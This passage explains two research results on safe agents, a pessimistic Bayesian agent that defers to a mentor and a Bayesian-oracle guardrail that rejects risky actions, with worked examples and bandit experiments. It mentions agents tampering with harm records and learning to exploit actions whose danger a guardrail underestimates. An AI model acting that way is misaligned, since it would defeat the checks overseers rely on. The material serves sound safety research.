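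Suppose a delivery robot has five models of a road and can cross or wait.

| Model | Weight | Running total | Reward for crossing | Reward for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 25% | 85% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 8% | 93% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4% | 97% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 3% | 100% | 0.9 | 0 |

With β at 90%, the robot keeps the first three models and crosses. With β at 95%, it also keeps the fourth, in which crossing is a disaster, so it waits. With β at 98%, it keeps all five, and both actions have a worst case of zero. The robot then asks a mentor, such as a person, to choose for it. It also sometimes asks when the mentor seems likely to do much better than the robot's own worst-case estimate.

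Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least about as well as its mentor, and that the chance of its asking for help falls toward zero. They also prove a safety result. Take any event that has never happened, such as a ruptured tank. The probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w)

where w is the true model's starting weight. The number c is the relative weight of a gloomy copy of the true model, which makes the same predictions until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

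The proof uses the fact that no evidence can separate the true model from its gloomy copy until the event happens, so the copy's weight relative to the true model stays the same. The true model's weight is also unlikely ever to fall far below its starting value. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will therefore probably keep the copy. Under the copy, causing the event earns nothing, so the agent chooses another action or asks the mentor. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

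However, the agent can ignore very little under this guarantee. If w is one in a thousand and c is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires 1 − β to be at most 10⁻¹¹. Cohen and Hutter note that a period of mentor-led training could make w much larger in practice.

The results assume that the true environment is among the agent's models, that the mentor's policy is among its models of the mentor, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The safety result also requires that it not be too hard to compute whether the event has happened. It does not cover events that the mentor causes or events that have happened before. Nobody can run the agent with a rich set of models, because the calculations are intractable.

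Bounded rewards protect the agent from vast promises, but pessimism can make it easier to threaten. Suppose 1 − β is 10⁻¹¹ and a mugger threatens to cut the agent's reward to zero forever if it refuses to pay. If the agent gives a weight of 10⁻¹⁰ to a model in which the threat is real, that model must be in the set because its weight exceeds 1 − β. The worst-case reward for refusing is then zero. The agent will pay unless another model in the set predicts zero reward for paying, in which case it asks the mentor. The threat would have little effect on an agent that maximizes expected reward.

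### Bounds on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar idea to check another agent's actions. Its guardrail estimates the highest probability that an action causes harm under any plausible theory, and rejects the action if that probability is above a limit.

One theorem covers observations that are independent and come from a single fixed distribution. The guardrail picks the theory with the highest product of weight and predicted probability of harm. If all the theories are distinct and the true one starts with a weight above zero, then after enough data the chosen theory always gives harm at least as high a probability as the true one does. The theorem gives no bound on how much data this takes.

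An agent's own actions change what it sees, so a second result drops these assumptions about the data. The guardrail keeps a theory if its weight is at least a share α of the combined weight of that theory and all the more probable ones. With an α of 5%, it keeps the first three of the robot's five models. It drops the fourth because that model's 4% is less than 5% of the running total of 97%. If α is less than δ times the true theory's starting weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always kept. The highest probability of harm among the kept theories is then never lower than the true theory's. For a true theory that starts at one in a thousand and a δ of 1%, α must be below one in 100,000.

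Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails on a simulated ten-armed gambling machine that explodes if a payout is too high. The agent played up to 25 times and had to learn how much each arm tended to pay. With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent died often. For actions with a true 50% chance of an explosion, a large α usually led the guardrail to underestimate the danger.

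Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths when the limit was a 10% risk of death per action, because the risk accumulates over repeated actions. If every play carries a 10% risk, the chance of dying within 25 plays is about 93%.

Another reason to keep α small is that some theories differ only about the future. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when the system *records* harm. Both make the same predictions as long as the recording works, so data from that period can't favor either. If α is small enough, the guardrail will probably keep both and can reject a first attempt to tamper with the records, provided the true theory counts tampering as harm.

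Bengio and colleagues leave several problems open, including how to limit overcaution and how to calculate the weights efficiently. A practical guardrail would probably use a neural network to estimate the probabilities, and the agent it checks might learn to find actions whose danger the network underestimates.
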